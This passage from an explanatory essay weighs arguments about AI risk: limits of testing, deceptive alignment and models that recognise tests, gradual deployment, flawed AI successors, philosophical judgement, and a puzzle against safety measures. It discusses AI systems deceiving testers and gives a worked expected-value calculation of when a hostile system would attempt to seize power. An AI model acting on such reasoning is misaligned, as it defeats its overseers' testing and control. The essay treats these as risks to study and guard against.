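The rule also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of what the system will meet. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor on a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate when its makers validated it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. A thousand tests may also be variations on only 20 kinds of situation. If the system handles either all the variations of a kind or none, the developer has in effect run 20 tests,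 and the system could still fail in about 14 per cent of kinds.

Tests are even less informative about a system that recognises them. If a model behaves well because it can tell that researchers are watching, clean results, however many, show only how it behaves when watched. In the worrying version of this, which researchers call deceptive alignment, a system appears to share its developers' aims until it has enough power to stop pretending. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add further safeguards.

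Poor judgement can make a hostile system easier to catch in testing. Suppose such a system recognises 99 per cent of tests and gives itself away in the rest. Its chance of getting through 1,000 tests undetected is about 0.004 per cent. A system that is error-prone at everything is therefore unlikely to keep deceiving its testers. But jagged capability allows a system to be excellent at spotting tests and poor at much else. Developers may also mistake a revealing error for an innocent one if the system makes many innocent errors.

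A model can also confuse testing with real life without any deceptive aim, as Mythos 5 did when it mistook the live internet for a simulation. Good behaviour in tests would then be no protection, because the model's worst conduct came from mistaking a real situation for a test.

### Gradual deployment

Critics of the catastrophe stories can accept all of this and answer that no set of tests has to be perfect, because deployment is itself a long series of tests. People give a system a little responsibility, watch what happens and then give it a little more. A later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, restates this view, claiming that a long causal chain separates increases in capability from their effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI. A long chain gives people many chances to notice problems.

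The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress, replies that the most aggressive users set the pace. Hospitals were slow to adopt tools like the sepsis predictor because managers had to approve and pay for them. But 76 per cent of doctors in one study were using ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their institutions. In 2025 the social network X released an update of its chatbot Grok that the AI Futures Project calls untested, and Grok then called itself "MechaHitler". The company briefly withdrew the chatbot, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions afterwards.

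The group also argues that the most important users are the AI companies themselves, which face few regulations and adopt their own models immediately. The incidents of 2026 support this. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran mostly on a model that OpenAI had not released, so the harm came before the first step of gradual deployment. A company that wants to benefit from early, low-stakes tests has to apply the same caution to its own experiments.

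Gradual change can also be fast. The AI Futures Project compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which you still wouldn't want to ski down. *AI is not normal technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually "at first" but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. The danger depends on whether people can learn from one step before they take the next. If it takes a year to discover that a system misjudges some rare situation, and companies replace their systems every four months, they will have replaced them three times by then.

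### Bids for power that fail

Bad judgement can itself be dangerous, because it might lead a system to try to seize power when it has no real prospect of keeping it. Suppose a system values success at 100 points, loses 30 if it fails and people retrain it, and scores zero if it does nothing. Trying is worthwhile for the system if its chance of success is above 30 ÷ 130, or about 23 per cent. A system that knows its true chance is 5 per cent will not try, but one that mistakenly puts the same chance at 40 per cent will expect to gain 22 points and go ahead, when it should expect to lose 23.5.

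People can deter a hostile system that has good judgement by making success unlikely, but this doesn't work on a system that overestimates its chances. Such a system might act anyway. Its attempt would probably fail, but it might shut down a power grid or wreck a bank's records before anyone stopped it.

Russell does not think it particularly plausible that superintelligent AI will destroy us, partly because he expects early warnings. He thinks people would then either work out how to make AI safe or put very strong restrictions on its development. A failed bid for power would be a very clear warning, but a hostile system with excellent judgement would wait until it could win, without giving any warning. Poor judgement therefore makes attempts more likely but each one less deadly. Whether that is better overall depends on how much damage a failed attempt does and how well people respond to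 it.

### Flawed successors

A capable system could also make mistakes while building another system. The AI Futures Project expects AI to begin improving itself in a loop within two to ten years. If each generation does much of the work of designing and training the next, an error in that work can change the next generation's aims without anyone intending it.

If each generation of AI has a 95 per cent chance of passing its aims on intact, the chance that the original aims survive ten generations is about 60 per cent. If people catch and correct half of the errors, that chance rises to about 78 per cent. Even if a machine wants to preserve its goals, as Häggström argues it would, it may fail to build a successor that shares them, just as its own developers might have failed to give it the goals they intended.

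A system that understood this risk might ask people to check its work, or refuse to build a successor. But it would have to know the limits of its own skill in a field where it may be better than any human, and where few people could point out its mistakes.

### Questions that give no feedback

A programmer whose program crashes knows that something is wrong, but usually nothing happens when someone gives a wrong answer to a philosophical question. In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) bases an argument on this sort of difficulty. He thinks that a good long-term future depends on getting many philosophical questions right, and that people find them very hard.

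For example, a powerful and well-meaning system might have to decide whether simulated minds can suffer. If it wrongly concluded that they can't, it could run billions of miserable ones to forecast the weather. The forecasts would all be accurate, so nothing in them would reveal the mistake.

Dai lists five ways in which things might go right:

- People solve the important problems in advance and program in the answers.
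- People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and build that understanding into AI.
- AI learns to reason about philosophy from people, or from simulations of them.
- Everyone agrees to halt technological progress for thousands or millions of years while people think.
- AI systems accept correction from their users, and enough users care about getting the answers right.

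He thinks something is likely to go wrong on each of these paths, given commercial competition and how hard it is for people to coordinate.

One reader objected that listing the solutions one can think of is an argument from lack of imagination. He cited quantum electrodynamics, which became the most precise theory in physics although its mathematics is still inconsistent, and suggested that people might likewise manage AI well without settling its philosophical foundations. Another reader suggested that only the best possible future requires answers to the hard questions, while a pretty good one might not. Dai agrees that there is a significant chance of getting lucky this way but doesn't want to rely on it.

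A third reader was more hopeful about the last path on the list, because people can ask an AI system that accepts correction to help with the philosophy. The reader argued that humans are only just capable of philosophy, so AI might have more room to improve on them there than in engineering. Dai answered that developers may spend far more on technical ability because customers pay for it, which could leave AI with a worse balance between technical and philosophical ability than people have. He also worries that a system that keeps consulting its users could gradually distort their values through its questions.

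METR found that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This fits Dai's concern, though it is limited evidence about systems that are still changing quickly. The same lack of feedback affects strategy. A government that asks an AI system whether a threat will prevent a war sees only one outcome, and can't rerun events to find out whether the advice was good.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* describes a way round the problem proposed by the researcher Carl Shulman. Developers would build several superintelligences that form their beliefs in different ways, find out which does best on questions with checkable answers, and then ask that one the questions whose answers can't be checked. This works if the same habits of thought succeed on both kinds of question. KataGo gives reason to doubt this, since excellence at most positions may not extend to the rest. Developers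 could partly test the assumption by checking whether the system that does best on mathematics also does best at forecasting elections, but they could never test whether its success extends to philosophy.

Training for obedience may also impair a model's judgement. According to *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, developers who want a model to be sure that it should follow human values may teach it to suppress any reasoning that raises doubts, even though a good philosopher would have doubts about such a question. The model might then reason badly about values in general, or keep its doubts and hide them. Anthropic asks Claude to accept correction even when it disagrees, which avoids part of this conflict because a model can doubt that its instructions are right without resisting them.

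### Safety measures and the doomed climber

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024) argue in *AI Safety* that if capable systems will keep making mistakes, trying to prevent those mistakes could make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It is kinder to refuse, because the chalk won't stop her from falling but will help her climb higher first, so that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

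Their argument about AI has four premises:

| Premise | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Certain Failure | A safety failure will occur at some point |
| Getting Worse | The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be |
| Comparison | We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't |
| Common Decency | We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse |

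Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If all four premises are true, we should not provide the safety measures. They present this as a puzzle, in which reasoning that looks sound leads to a conclusion few people can accept. They exempt ordinary precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous later.

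Getting Worse is a familiar idea. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down speakers' statements about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes to three speakers the claim that a more capable system can do more damage when it fails. The testing process described above also fits Comparison uncomfortably well. Tests remove the systems that fail often, people trust the remaining ones with more, and their rare failures happen when more is at stake.

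Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. Optimists reject Certain Failure. They need safety to improve faster than the danger grows, because fewer failures may just mean that the first one comes later and is larger. For example, if the chance of a failure stays at 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one in a century is 63 per cent, and it keeps rising towards certainty over longer periods. If the yearly chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total chance never exceeds about 2 per cent.

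Cappelen and colleagues doubt that anyone could keep halving the yearly chance of failure forever, because every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, which limit its reliability. Greater safety also demands ever more precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. And if people use AI to improve safety as fast as AI becomes dangerous, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad moment may be enough to cause a failure. These are good reasons for doubt, but they don't make failure certain. Unless failure is nearly certain, preventing one now can be worth the risk that this only delays one.

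Others would focus on limiting the damage, which challenges Getting Worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept that this is sometimes possible but think it faces the same obstacles. They add that such measures may change when failures happen, and that greater variation in timing is harmful if damage grows steeply the longer a failure is delayed. For example, if the damage equals the square of the number of years before the failure, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. An even chance of failure in year 2 or year 8 has the same average date, but the average damage is (4 + 64) ÷ 2, or 34 units.

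The remaining reply is that focusing on the first failure ignores everything else that matters. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it is obviously right, even though the first attack to succeed will then be fifteen times as deadly. Cappelen and colleagues agree, but they say AI is different because nobody can be sure that the later disasters will happen anyway, and because losing the village might lead people to protect the town. Safe-looking AI might also attract more money and make the final disaster happen sooner.

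People can learn from failures too. Cappelen and colleagues discuss the idea that a worse first failure would teach people more, and answer that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. That doesn't follow if people change how they climb after a fall. But learning may still support their conclusion, since a small early failure could teach nearly as much as a large one while doing far less harm. The incidents of 2026 caused no reported deaths and led to detailed investigations.

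The argument is weakest against measures that restrict a system's power as well as its mistakes. Cappelen and colleagues concede something close to this. With handles fixed to the rock, the climber would climb higher, but she could also grab one as she fell, so giving her handles might be a great idea. For an AI agent, the equivalents would include backups it cannot delete, spending limits and permissions that expire. A rule that nobody may give a system more power until people can undo its worst mistakes goes further, because it limits the system's power as well as the harm from its mistakes. Comparison is false of such a rule, since AI would be less powerful at its first failure than it would have been without the rule.
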